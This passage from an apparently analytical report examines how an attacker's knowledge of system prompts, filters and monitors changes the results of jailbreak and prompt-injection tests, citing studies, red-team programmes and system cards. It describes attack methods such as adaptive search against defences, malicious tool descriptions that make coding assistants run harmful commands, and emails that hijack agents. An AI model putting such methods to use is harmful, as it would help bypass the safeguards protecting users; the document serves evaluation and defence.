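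### How stolen knowledge ages

A stolen part shows the system as it was on the day of the theft. Operators keep changing their systems, but they rarely replace everything in one release.

| Stolen part | What makes it out of date | What may stay useful |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune | Further training | Weaknesses that come from the base model |
| Add-on | Further training or a new base model | The purpose of the fine-tune |
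| Filter weights | Retraining the filter | Mistakes that the new version repeats |
| Filter training data | A new policy on what to block | Most of the examples |
| Source code | A patch | The overall design |
| Internal documents | New procedures | Habits, such as how the company names things |

A filter's stolen training data is likely to stay useful to an attacker for longer than its stolen weights. An operator who retrains the filter will probably reuse most of the old examples, so an attacker who has them can anticipate the next version as well as the current one.

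Anthropic's releases suggest how long a stolen part might stay current. Fable 5 was the newest Fable model for 84 days and Fable 5.1 for 69, so a part stolen at a random moment in that period would have had an average of about 38 days left before the next release. This is only a rough guide to how long the part would have been useful, because a developer may keep older models in service, as Anthropic did when it used Opus 4.8 to answer some of the requests that Fable 5's filters had flagged.

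There is little evidence on whether attacks carry over from one version to the next. The clearest figures come from OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November. On an internal benchmark, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra (summarised in O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*).

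This drop is not good evidence of the normal rate of ageing, because OpenAI had worked on this particular weakness. Its interface now discards the protected reasoning if a user edits an earlier message, and classifiers look for leaked reasoning in the text that the model sends to outside tools. The figures show that a developer can fix a weakness it knows about, but they don't cover attacks that the developer has never seen. They also concern the extraction of reasoning, not requests for harmful help.

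The nearest evidence on unknown attacks comes from Tan and colleagues' work on fine-tuned models. In their tests, an extra round of training on human preferences only slightly weakened attacks developed on the base model. They tested small open models, and a frontier developer changes much more between versions. Still, the result suggests that routine retraining on the same base is a poor equivalent of changing Kerckhoffs's key.

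Copying a model through its interface avoids much of the ageing problem, because the copier can start again with each new model, whereas someone who stole a filter has to break in again to get the next one. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Copiers also reach the most advanced models early. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and its only case involving a Fable or Mythos-class model was illicit distillation.

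Operators can easily measure how quickly stolen parts of their own systems become less useful to an attacker. They can save every attack that worked in the last red-team exercise and rerun it on each new version, before and after any specific fix. If they have retrained a filter, they can also give testers the old filter's weights and count how many attacks developed on it also get past the new one. If few do, that would be a reason to retrain on a regular schedule, since operators may never learn of a theft.

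## How much do test results change when the attacker knows more?

Extra knowledge can change a test result a great deal, but few tests isolate its effect. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a controlled comparison. Its attack on simulated coding assistants succeeded 20% of the time when the attacker didn't have the assistant's system prompt and 70% when the attacker did. Better-known studies report jumps from near zero to above 90%, but their stronger attackers also had more computing power and more feedback.

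Most of this evidence concerns prompt injection, in which a third party hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. The agent then follows those instructions instead of its user's. Jailbreaks and prompt injections use similar methods, but *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) calls them fundamentally different problems. The figures may therefore not apply to jailbreaks, such as a user trying to get weapons advice from a chatbot.

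### Twelve defences under stronger attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (USENIX Security 2026), Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The papers that proposed these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but their own attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

The study's attackers repeatedly proposed texts, saw how well they did, and revised the best ones. Some attackers were models that improved through reinforcement learning, some were search programs in which a language model rewrote earlier attempts, and some were people. The study describes three levels of access: the target model's weights, the scores it gives each possible output, or only its final output.

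Two of the 12 defences are simple changes to the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after any untrusted material. Nasr and colleagues report that fixed attacks from a standard test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, while their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

Their full results vary more than that. In each cell below, the first figure is for the fixed attacks and the second is for the adaptive search, which could use up to 800 queries per scenario.

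| Model | No defence | Spotlighting | Prompt Sandwiching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 21% → 95% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% → 100% | 28% → 99% | 25% → 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% → 96% | 1% → 99% | 4% → 99% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% → 75% | 0% → 47% | 0% → 69% |

The 1% comes from MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama that its developers had trained to resist prompt injection. It already stopped nearly all the fixed attacks without Spotlighting. On GPT-5 Mini, the search never got near 95%, and Spotlighting may even have helped.

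In the column without a defence, attackers had no defence to know about, yet success against Gemini 2.5 Pro still rose from 30% to 100%. That rise must have come from the search, with its many attempts and feedback. The rise with Spotlighting in place was almost identical, so it is very weak evidence that knowing about Spotlighting helps an attacker.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence would break, not how much effort that took, so they did not try to separate these causes. Their reinforcement-learning attacker received the methods section of each defence's paper, but it also got a score for every attempt and 32 sessions of five attempts on each sample.

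The researchers also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. On the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attacked, at least one person succeeded on every scenario, and the search succeeded on 69%. Participants weren't told that any defences might be in place, so people can evidently beat these defences without knowing about them beforehand. But participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as they happened, which someone who plants instructions in a stranger's email usually can't do.

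### Persistence, feedback and skill

Some newer studies measure these other advantages one at a time. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), three frontier models attacked and defended in 21 scenarios, such as keeping a password secret or reviewing a paper fairly. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could read the replies to its earlier attempts, while the defender started afresh each round.

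| Defender | Success in the first round | Success within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

(The abstract that Jain and colleagues published for the ICML 2026 conference gives slightly different figures, 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds.)

An attacker with 15 attempts is more likely to succeed than an attacker with one, even if it learns nothing between attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance, at least one of 15 would succeed 1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14% of the time, which isn't far below the result for Gemini. A separate control gives better evidence of learning. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but no record of them won none.

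Tests that seem to assume the same attacker also differ in how much feedback the attacker gets. OpenAI's automated red-teaming model, described in *GPT-Red* (2026), has only black-box access to its target and a limited number of queries. But it sometimes receives a record of everything the target did after an attack, and often the probability the target assigned to each token. Few outsiders would get that much information from a deployed product.

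An attacker's skill can matter as much as anything it knows. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an attacker from 16 AI agents that share notes, and tested it on 100 scenarios with the target's external defences switched off. Within 150 queries, agents running on Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against that model 27% of the time, while agents running on the stronger Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 66% of the time. Letting the weaker agents read the target's reasoning raised their success rate to 39%.

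Kurakin and colleagues also varied how much the attackers knew about attacking in general. They gave some teams notes on strategies that had worked against an older Gemini model and gave others none. The notes tripled the weaker attacker's success rate, from 9% to 27%, but the stronger attacker did about equally well with them (66%) and without them (65%). If this holds more widely, such notes will matter less as attackers improve, because a strong attacker soon works out the same strategies without them. But these notes were about methods, and a strong attacker can't work out a secret fact about a particular product in the same way.

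### Comparisons that vary knowledge

Xie and colleagues came closest to varying that kind of fact alone. They built simulated versions of five coding assistants from leaked system prompts and ran them all on Claude Sonnet 4. The attacker could add one malicious tool to the assistant's list, and tried to describe it so that the assistant would run a harmful command whatever the user asked for. A language model wrote and revised the description under three conditions, with 100 test cases for each assistant:

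| Assistant | No system prompt | Related public prompt | Exact prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 6% | 80% | 93% |
| Copilot | 34% | 85% | 70% |
| Cline | 61% | 79% | 71% |
| Trae | 1% | 76% | 73% |
| Windsurf | 0% | 35% | 43% |
| Average | 20% | 71% | 70% |

The middle column represents an attacker who finds an outdated or slightly different version of the prompt online. On average, that version was as useful as the exact text, so rewording a leaked prompt is unlikely to restore much protection.

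The 50-point gap probably overstates how much the prompt helps an attacker, because Xie and colleagues designed their method around having it. The 20% comes from running that method without its main input, and a real attacker without the prompt would choose a different method. The gap is also an average. The prompt added 87 points against Cursor but only 10 against Cline, which is open source. The training data of the language model that wrote the attacks may already have included information about Cline, though the study didn't test this.

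Simulation also made the attack look stronger. With more training examples, the method reached an 87% success rate against the simulated assistants, but the best descriptions succeeded only 50% of the time against the real products. Xie and colleagues attribute the drop partly to defences that the simulations lacked.

In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues tested a defence called MELON both with and without the attacker knowing about it. MELON runs an agent twice, the second time replacing the user's request with an instruction to summarise the material the agent has read. If the agent still takes one of the same actions, the instruction to take it probably came from the material and not from the user. The defence relies partly on the attacker not knowing about the second run. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search for attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about MELON and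 95% when the attacker knew its full design. That knowledge cut the failure rate from 24% to 5%, but this is one defence on one model, and results varied a lot between runs of the search.

Knowledge made less difference against a filter that keeps Uber's AI agents to their intended jobs. In *Persona Guardrail*, Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026) gave AI attackers one of three briefings: the general architecture, the exact model and the structure of its prompt, or the full list of requests the filter allows. The list helped most, but the filter still blocked over 85% of attempts by the strongest attacker that had it, compared with over 90% in every other case. Attackers who already knew there was a filter gained no further advantage from knowing the exact model.

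The attackers in that test were commercial models with their own safety training, and they refused to write between 17% and 71% of the first-turn attacks. The results may therefore understate what a willing attacker could do. The order still makes sense, because an attacker targeting the chemistry tutor could use a list of permitted topics to work out how to disguise a question, while the name of the filter's underlying model wouldn't help with that.

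Knowing the model's name can help with other attacks. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 series of attacks that had already succeeded. They worked again 67% of the time on the same model but only 12% of the time on the other two, so an attacker who prepares in advance needs to know which model to practise on. Including the model's name can also make planted instructions more effective. In *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025), correctly naming both the user and the model raised attack success by 4.1%, while wrong guesses lowered it slightly.

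### Informed attackers that nobody tests

Researchers who propose a defence often describe an attacker who knows about it and then leave that attacker out of their experiments. A clear example is Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026), in *AlcaTRAz*, who describe a defence that inserts punctuation into a user's prompt according to a learned rule. The punctuation disrupts many jailbreaks but rarely changes the meaning of an ordinary question. They define three attackers:

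- A defence-unaware attacker writes jailbreaks for the bare model.
- A defence-aware attacker knows that a defence of this kind is running, but not the exact rule.
- A rule-aware attacker knows the rule and can refine attacks against the whole system.

The experiments cover 33 open-weight models and 22 types of jailbreak, but only an attacker who is unaware of the defence. The defence cut the share of highly harmful responses from 49.8% to 26.9%. It was much less effective against a type of jailbreak that finds its wording by random search, lowering the median harmfulness score from 10 to 8 out of 10. An attacker who knew the rule could run a similar search against the defended system.

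Reš and colleagues do not claim that their defence is robust against adaptive attackers, and they cite work in which such attackers beat similar defences, in most cases more than 95% of the time. The paper also includes a diagram of the learned rule, so any reader can use knowledge of the rule in an attack.

*TRIS* (2026), which proposes a defence against documents planted in the sources a model searches, has the same gap. It defines four levels of attacker knowledge but tests only the lower two. Yet according to *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), any claim of robustness depends on how the defence performs against an attacker who knows it. Such tests take a lot of work because the attacker has to develop new attacks for each defended system instead of reusing a standard set. Researchers also have little incentive to break their own work, although Nasr and colleagues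 point out that they are often the best people to do it.

A defence tested only against attackers who didn't know about it may still be useful, because many real attackers copy jailbreaks from the internet. The 26.9% figure is a reasonable estimate of how often copied jailbreaks would get highly harmful answers from such models, but not of how often attacks would do so once the defence became well known.

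### An experiment that would isolate knowledge

A red team could measure how much an attacker's knowledge matters by changing only the briefing and keeping everything else the same. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They ran 22,500 automated attacks with the same attacking model and method, and varied only the instructions. The instructions differed in wording and detail, not in what they revealed about the target's defences, but the same design would work for both.

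Applied to the chemistry tutor, the experiment would use one fixed version of the product, the same attackers, the same harmful requests, and equal limits on queries and computing power. Every attacker would see the same information after each attempt. The team would then compare four briefings:

1. The tutor's public website.
2. The website and the tutor's real system prompt.
3. The website and a system prompt of similar length from another tutoring product.
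4. The website, the real system prompt and a description of what the filters block.

The third briefing is a placebo, because adding a long system prompt to a briefing could change the results even if the prompt's content were useless. Feffer and colleagues found that short and long instructions led to more successful attacks than medium-length ones, and that instructions with examples did better than those without. The difference between the second and third briefings shows how much the content helps the attacker.

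Human testers can't forget a briefing, so each should get only one, chosen at random. AI attackers can restart with an empty memory, so each can use all four briefings in turn, which keeps differences in skill out of the comparison. The AI attackers should be helpful-only models, which are trained to answer every request. Otherwise, one briefing might seem to work better only because it triggered fewer refusals. The team should also include both a weak and a strong attacker, since Kurakin and colleagues' notes helped one far more than the other.

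Testers with the first briefing who extract the system prompt during the test should stay in their group, because real attackers can do the same, but the team should record when they extracted it. A stolen filter would need a separate experiment, because it gives the attacker unlimited private feedback as well as knowledge.

How many attempts the team needs depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates *p₁* and *p₂* at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

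n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a difference between success rates of 20% and 70% takes only about 12 independent attempts per group. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% takes about 290, so a small exercise could easily miss it. Repeated attempts by one tester at the same request aren't independent, so they count for less.

The team should also record how many queries each success took. If both groups eventually break nearly everything, their success rates will look the same even if informed attackers needed a tenth as many queries. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, Nasr and colleagues' search needed a median of 13 queries without a defence and 14 with Spotlighting, so Spotlighting barely slowed it down. With Protect AI's filter, it needed 30.

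### Does secrecy count as protection?

The best argument for secrecy is that it makes attackers spend more time on the live service, where the operator can watch them. Suppose the experiment showed that attackers who know what the filters block need 40 queries for their first success against the tutor, and attackers who don't know need 400. If the filters flag half of these queries and the company closes an account after 20 flags, the informed attacker needs one account and the uninformed attacker needs ten. The company then has nine more bans from which it could notice a pattern.

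The benefit of secrecy depends on monitoring. Without monitoring, secrecy delays the attacker by only an afternoon. The benefit also disappears if the attacker can learn the secret offline or from someone who already knows it. Nasr and colleagues argue that nobody should call a defence cryptographically secure if a group of ordinary AI chips can break it in a day. That seems right, though a day's delay is still valuable to an operator who would notice the attack within an hour.

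The main argument against secrecy is that a secret posted online no longer protects against anyone who reads the post, whereas a filter that misses one attack in ten still stops the other nine. An operator who multiplies the filter's failure rate by the small chance that any one attacker knows the secret will therefore underestimate the risk, because after a leak all the attackers may know it at the same time.

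Secrecy can also hide a flaw that the operator should have fixed. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes a reported vulnerability in the coding assistant Windsurf that let attackers use details from its leaked prompt to misuse a tool for reading web pages and steal configuration files. The tool lacked enough protection, and keeping the prompt secret would have left that flaw for someone else to find.

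Outside testers could have found such a flaw earlier if they had known where to look. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human red teams the details of every defence and making defences easy for outsiders to examine. Uber compromised by publishing its method, its test set and the lists of allowed and blocked requests from its experiments, while withholding the filter's production prompt for security and commercial reasons. Outsiders can build and attack a similar filter, but they can't check how well their results apply to the one Uber uses.

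Researchers who keep their attacks secret create a similar problem. Kurakin and colleagues found only one adaptive attack with public code that they could reproduce, and it broke 2 of 80 scenarios. Their own attacker broke 6, using at most 25 queries to the target for each. A developer who tested only with the public tool might conclude that the problem was nearly solved.

A leaked system prompt is also hard to replace. In Xie and colleagues' results, a related prompt helped the attacker as much as the exact one, which suggests that rewording a leaked prompt restores much less security than changing the key does under Kerckhoffs's principle. An operator would have to change what the prompt does, and probably change the product too.

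Some defences do contain something like a proper key. Data Sentinel, one of the 12 that Nasr and colleagues attacked, asks a separate model to repeat a secret code while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the code, the text has probably hijacked it. The code is small and easy to change, but changing it wouldn't have stopped the attack. Nasr and colleagues found texts that left the checking model able to repeat the code and still redirected the main model to a different task. (While developing these texts, their attacker received scores based on how likely the checking model was to repeat the code, which a real attacker might not have.)

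The operator can therefore count secrecy as a delay, provided they have measured the delay and monitor the service well enough to use it. They should stop counting it as soon as the secret leaks, though they may not learn of the leak for some time. Secrecy shouldn't count as evidence that a safeguard works, because that evidence has to come from a test in which the attackers know the design.

Transparency laws allow AI developers some secrecy. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires large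 developers to publish a safety framework. Such a framework can explain that a product has filters and how the developer tests them without including a system prompt or a list of blocked wordings. If these laws cover the developer of the tutor's base model, an attacker can read about that developer's safeguards in general terms but will have to find the details elsewhere.

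## What are red teams told today?

Government testers of frontier models get much more information than an ordinary attacker could, while participants in public challenges get little beyond what anyone can read. The private companies that developers hire as testers fall somewhere in between. Most public information about what testers are told comes from the developers themselves.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers

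On September 12, 2025, both companies described their work with UK AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) covers tests of the safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. OpenAI gave UK AISI:

- prototypes of safeguards that it had not released
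- helpful-only models, with some of the usual guardrails removed
- its internal policy guidance on biological misuse
- the written reasoning of its monitor models, which judge whether a conversation is dangerous
- the option of having some mitigations switched off, so that testers could examine one part at a time.

OpenAI also turned off account bans for the testers. The work began in May 2025 and ran through both launches that summer, with meetings about once a week.

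Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar access to its constitutional classifiers. CAISI and UK AISI tested several versions before release, in configurations ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Anthropic told them how the safeguards fitted together, which vulnerabilities it knew about, which specific requests it prohibited and how it judged the answers. They could also see the classifiers' scores in real time. UK AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that both companies shared non-public tools and details of their safeguards.

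On the working scale, these testers fall between the informed attacker and an attacker who has stolen the filter and so wouldn't have to send every attempt to the developer.

### What the testers found

UK AISI's work led to more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI responded by changing the product's engineering, correcting how it enforced its policies and training some classifiers further. Some of the flaws were configuration mistakes that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. These mistakes may have been the most useful flaws to ordinary attackers, because someone who finds a route around the filters doesn't need to know how they work.

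UK AISI also found universal jailbreaks, which work on many prohibited requests without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI used a set of them to measure and improve its monitors. By the end of the rapid testing period, universal jailbreaks were still possible, but finding one took sophisticated techniques and set off many moderation flags. OpenAI concludes that its monitoring would probably catch and ban a malicious user who tried, but this is a prediction because bans were off during the tests.

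Anthropic's testers found that early classifiers were vulnerable to prompt injection and disguised requests, and Anthropic fixed or improved the detection of both. One universal jailbreak exposed a more general weakness, so Anthropic restructured its safeguards instead of patching that single attack. The testers later built an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one.

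CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent looked for security flaws in the product itself. Its team used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the version OpenAI had released. The team found two new vulnerabilities, which at first seemed useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with an attack that hijacked the AI agent, and the combination worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken over the agent's computer for that session and impersonated the user on websites the user had logged in to. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. Early access probably made this attack easier to find, but the attack worked on a public product, so there is little reason to discount the result.

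UK AISI has since broken the safeguards of a newer model, GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied, including in long tasks where the model acts as an agent. The testers therefore knew which requests they had to get through, and "universal" means that the jailbreak worked on all of them.

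### Why testers get more than attackers have

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, reports that many developers give testers "equal or greater affordances than what they expect adversaries to have". These can include the model's weights or higher rate limits. Developers do this to get a cautious estimate of risk. The Forum compares this practice to penetration testing, in which a company often lets hired hackers start inside part of its network.

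Red teams are told more than attackers would know mainly because they have less time. A small team tests for weeks, while a popular product faces many attackers for as long as it is on sale. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of testing across three campaigns on its biological safeguards. If 1,000 outsiders each spent three hours a week looking for a jailbreak, they would pass that total in less than two weeks. Testers who can read the monitor's reasoning waste fewer attempts, so each of their hours replaces several of an outsider's, though nobody has published a good estimate of how many.

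Testers also need inside access to find out which safeguards are stopping harmful questions, because an outsider sees only refusals. Suppose the chemistry tutor blocks all 100 harmful questions in a test. It answers 30 of them when only the input filter is switched off, and none when only the output filter is switched off. The input filter is then essential, and the output filter added nothing on those questions. An attacker who learns to get past the input filter therefore faces a much weaker system than testers would expect from the perfect score.

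Testers can compare jailbroken answers with those of a helpful-only model, which doesn't refuse requests. Many jailbreaks make a model's answers vaguer or less accurate, and testers can't measure that loss without this comparison. Anthropic also found that its testers could develop an attack on an unprotected model first and then refine it against stronger and stronger safeguards.

### Findings that needed inside information

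The drawback is that an outsider may find it hard to reproduce a break that depended on inside information. OpenAI says of its own results that real attackers would not have UK AISI's tools, information or exemption from bans, and that some of the failures would be much harder for them to find.

This is a reasonable argument about finding a jailbreak, but a much weaker one about using it. A tester might need live filter scores to develop a jailbreak, but the result is text that anyone who obtains it can send. A jailbreak that works only while a filter is switched off is different, because ordinary users can't switch filters off. A developer who doesn't distinguish between the two will either underestimate the risk from the first or overestimate the risk from the second.

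Some of the access is also less exclusive than it looks:

| What the testers had | The closest thing an attacker could get |
|---|---|
| Unreleased safeguards | The final version, after launch |
| A helpful-only model | An open-weight model with its refusals trained away |
| Internal policy guidance | The public usage policy, or a leaked document |
| The monitor's reasoning | The reasoning of a similar open-weight model |
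| Live filter scores | Scores from a surrogate or a stolen filter |
| No account bans | A supply of new accounts |
| Mitigations switched off | Nothing on the live service |

Attackers can learn something about how the monitor reasons, even though the monitor itself is private. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model that makes the final decision to block an answer as similar to gpt-oss-safeguard, whose weights OpenAI has released. An attacker can run gpt-oss-safeguard and read its reasoning. The private monitor has had special training and may judge many cases differently, so gpt-oss-safeguard could be a poor substitute.

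Neither company's account of the 2025 collaborations gives the number of queries behind each jailbreak, or matches individual jailbreaks to the information they depended on. A useful report would record this for every finding:

1. What the testers had to know to find it.
2. What someone would have to know, or have switched off, to use it.
3. How many queries it took and how many flags it set off.
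4. Whether it still worked from an ordinary account with every safeguard on.

The last item is cheap, because the testers already have the attack and only need to run it again.

Without such a record, a developer's own policy is difficult to apply. Anthropic's policy from that period, quoted in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), required red-teaming to show that attackers "with realistic access levels and resources" were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. If testers with better than realistic access fail, that is strong evidence that the safeguards meet the standard, but if they succeed, the result is hard to interpret until someone works out how much the extra access contributed.

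### Public challenges and bounties

Bounty programmes have the opposite strengths. When participants know only what the public knows, the developer can't attribute a successful attack to inside access. But if participants fail, the safeguards may still be weak against a better-informed attacker.

Anthropic ran a public challenge on an early version of its constitutional classifiers. It gave participants eight questions about chemical weapons and asked them to get the model to answer all eight. Software graded each answer against a list of details that a helpful-only model often included, and showed participants the results. Anthropic does not mention giving participants access to classifier scores or design documents.

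Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first question, four answered all eight. Each of the four took an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. After the first seven questions, the last took at least three more hours. The 339 exclude everyone who failed on the first question, so the success rate among all participants was below 1.2% (4/339).

The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants had their answers graded. Successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of feedback on the sixth question alone. Someone trying to make a weapon has no official grader, and without training in chemistry may not be able to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

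The feedback also complicates Anthropic's finding that jailbreaks make a model less capable. The average scores of jailbroken answers that passed add up to 38.7 points over the eight questions, compared with about 56 for a helpful-only model. But participants knew when they had passed, and Anthropic acknowledges that they probably then moved on instead of improving the answer. The scores fit this explanation well, since the jailbroken average was within 0.2 points of the pass mark on six of the eight questions. On one question, the jailbroken answers beat the helpful-only model by 4.8 to 4.4. An attacker who kept going might have lost much less capability than the totals suggest.

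In an earlier programme, 405 invited testers spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None found a universal jailbreak that got answers nearly as detailed as an unprotected model's to most of the questions. The two programmes defined success differently, so their results don't show that the public did better than the invited testers. The public challenge required a passing score on every question, but the pass mark was usually well below an unprotected model's score.

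These results are hard to compare with those of CAISI and UK AISI, who found several universal jailbreaks in Anthropic's classifiers, because the systems were different. Anthropic notes that the classifiers it deploys are smaller than the ones in the public challenge and have to block fewer harmless requests, which could make them easier to beat. Nobody has given a government team and a bounty team the same classifiers and the same amount of time, so it isn't clear how much of the difference in results comes from the briefing.

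Anthropic's continuing bounty offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. At 50 hours of work, the top reward comes to $520 an hour. Anthropic also planned to run its monitoring on the bounty traffic to test whether it could detect people who had got past the filters.

The bounty is part of Anthropic's argument that its safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic considers an attacker unlikely to find a universal jailbreak long before bounty hunters and other jailbreakers do, and it can often adjust its classifiers within 1 to 10 days of learning of one. The argument seems right for attackers who know about as much as the bounty hunters. It is much less convincing for an attacker who has stolen a filter and can practise in private, because the bounty hunters would be searching with worse information.

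Bounty hunters' knowledge also changes over time. When Anthropic made Fable 5 available again after its suspension, it published a detailed list of the cybersecurity harms that the model's classifiers are and aren't designed to prevent, along with a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks. A participant who joins after that starts with more information than one who joined at launch. Organisers could reduce the difference by sending every participant any relevant material that is already public.

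### What the guidance recommends

UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises, in five steps, the principles UK AISI published in February 2025 for evaluating safeguards against misuse. The developer states what its safeguards must achieve, describes the safeguards, collects evidence that they work, plans regular reassessments, and decides whether all this is enough. UK AISI also provides a template with specific questions for developers to answer, and has separately published an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough.

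The first step, which bears most directly on what testers should know, is where UK AISI recommends naming the attackers that the safeguards should stop and stating any assumptions about them. A developer following this advice would have to write down, for example, whether its attacker has read the system prompt. The summary doesn't prescribe a standard attacker or briefing, so two developers could both follow the steps and test against very different attackers.

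The summary also allows developers to withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties, which is understandable but could leave outside testers without the information they most need. It excludes security measures against model theft, leaving those to the developer's security team. That division of work is sensible, but the security team may treat the theft as its only concern while the safeguards team assumes it never happens. Neither would then plan for an attacker who steals a filter and uses it against the live service.

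In comments on draft US guidance, the civil liberties group CDT (2024) said that developers should teach red teams the common ways to get around safeguards and have them work in realistic deployment environments. Developers can do both, because a tester who knows these methods can still attack the product through the same chat window as everyone else.

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) suggested that instructions to testers might describe the model or product, its existing safeguards "where applicable", and the risks to concentrate on. For open-ended exploration, OpenAI often let people test as they chose. Within a year, it was going further in practice, showing UK AISI its monitors' reasoning.

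Ahmad and colleagues also compare the stages at which outsiders can test. Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it can do, but little about how safe the finished product will be. A version with safeguards may still lack the enforcement and response measures that apply to real users. Only the released product has all of these protections, and by then users already have access to it. The Frontier Model Forum similarly describes tests of single safeguards and of the whole system as complementary, because a flaw may appear only when parts that work well alone are combined.

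The tutor's makers can follow only some of this advice. They can give a red team their system prompt, their own filters' scores and their monitoring rules, and they can switch off any part they run. They probably can't switch off the base model developer's filters or see those filters' scores. Their report should list which parts the testers could see inside.

### What system cards disclose

A system card is where a customer or regulator would normally look for these details. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and added an appendix on September 29 about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. For several groups of testers, it states what they had:

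| Tester | What the card says they had | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own red team | The model's reasoning and internal safeguard policies | New jailbreaks, which OpenAI then mitigated |
| Four private companies | Feedback on which stage had blocked a request | No jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria |
| SecureBio, a nonprofit | Helpful-only and safeguarded versions | 82.9% of harmful biology requests refused |
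| GPT-Red, an automated attacker, against dots | The confirmation policy, tool definitions and operating limits | No successes |

The internal team found jailbreaks, while the four companies reported none that qualified. The internal team's better information may partly explain the difference, but the team also had a great deal of computing power. One measured portion of its automated work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the target model. The companies' result also doesn't show that they found no jailbreaks at all, because OpenAI counted only those that unlocked prohibited behaviour while leaving the model able to do the task.

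OpenAI calls the companies' access "grey-box" and explains what it means by the term. These testers know more than their briefing contains, because the same companies have worked on several launches and have learned OpenAI's policies, criteria and safeguards. A new company with the same briefing would probably do worse.

SecureBio's figure depends least on what testers know, because it comes from a fixed set of requests rather than an attempt to break the safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it answered fewer of the harmless ones (95.3%, compared with 99%).

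The test of dots comes closest to an informed attacker on the working scale. GPT-Red had to write emails that would trick an agent into leaking information or diverting payments, and it had the rules for when the agent asks its user for permission. It sent 16,600 malicious emails in 100 simulated runs without success. It then made 2,638 attempts in 100 chains, using the agent's responses to improve each email, and again failed every time. Attempts within a chain build on each other, so it is safer to count chains than attempts. With zero successes in 100 independent chains, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3% per chain.

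Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive information, and OpenAI changed the confirmation rules in response. OpenAI says the remaining attacks typically need a lot of preparation and either very permissive user instructions or advanced techniques across several services. Readers can use this description to judge whether their own agents are at risk, which they couldn't do from a success rate alone.

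The card's safeguards section describes no tests by a government body. Such tests may have taken place, but the card doesn't show whether UK AISI still gets the kind of access it had in 2025.

Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Fable 5 reports internal and external red-teaming of the cybersecurity safeguards. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after launch, someone publicly claimed to have jailbroken the model, and that Anthropic disputed the claim, citing its classifiers and extensive red-teaming. How much the red-teaming counts as evidence against such a claim depends on what information the testers had. A quick success from an ordinary account would be surprising if testers who could see the classifiers' scores had spent weeks without finding a way through, but much less so if the testers had only ordinary accounts themselves.

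## What do security levels imply about what attackers know?

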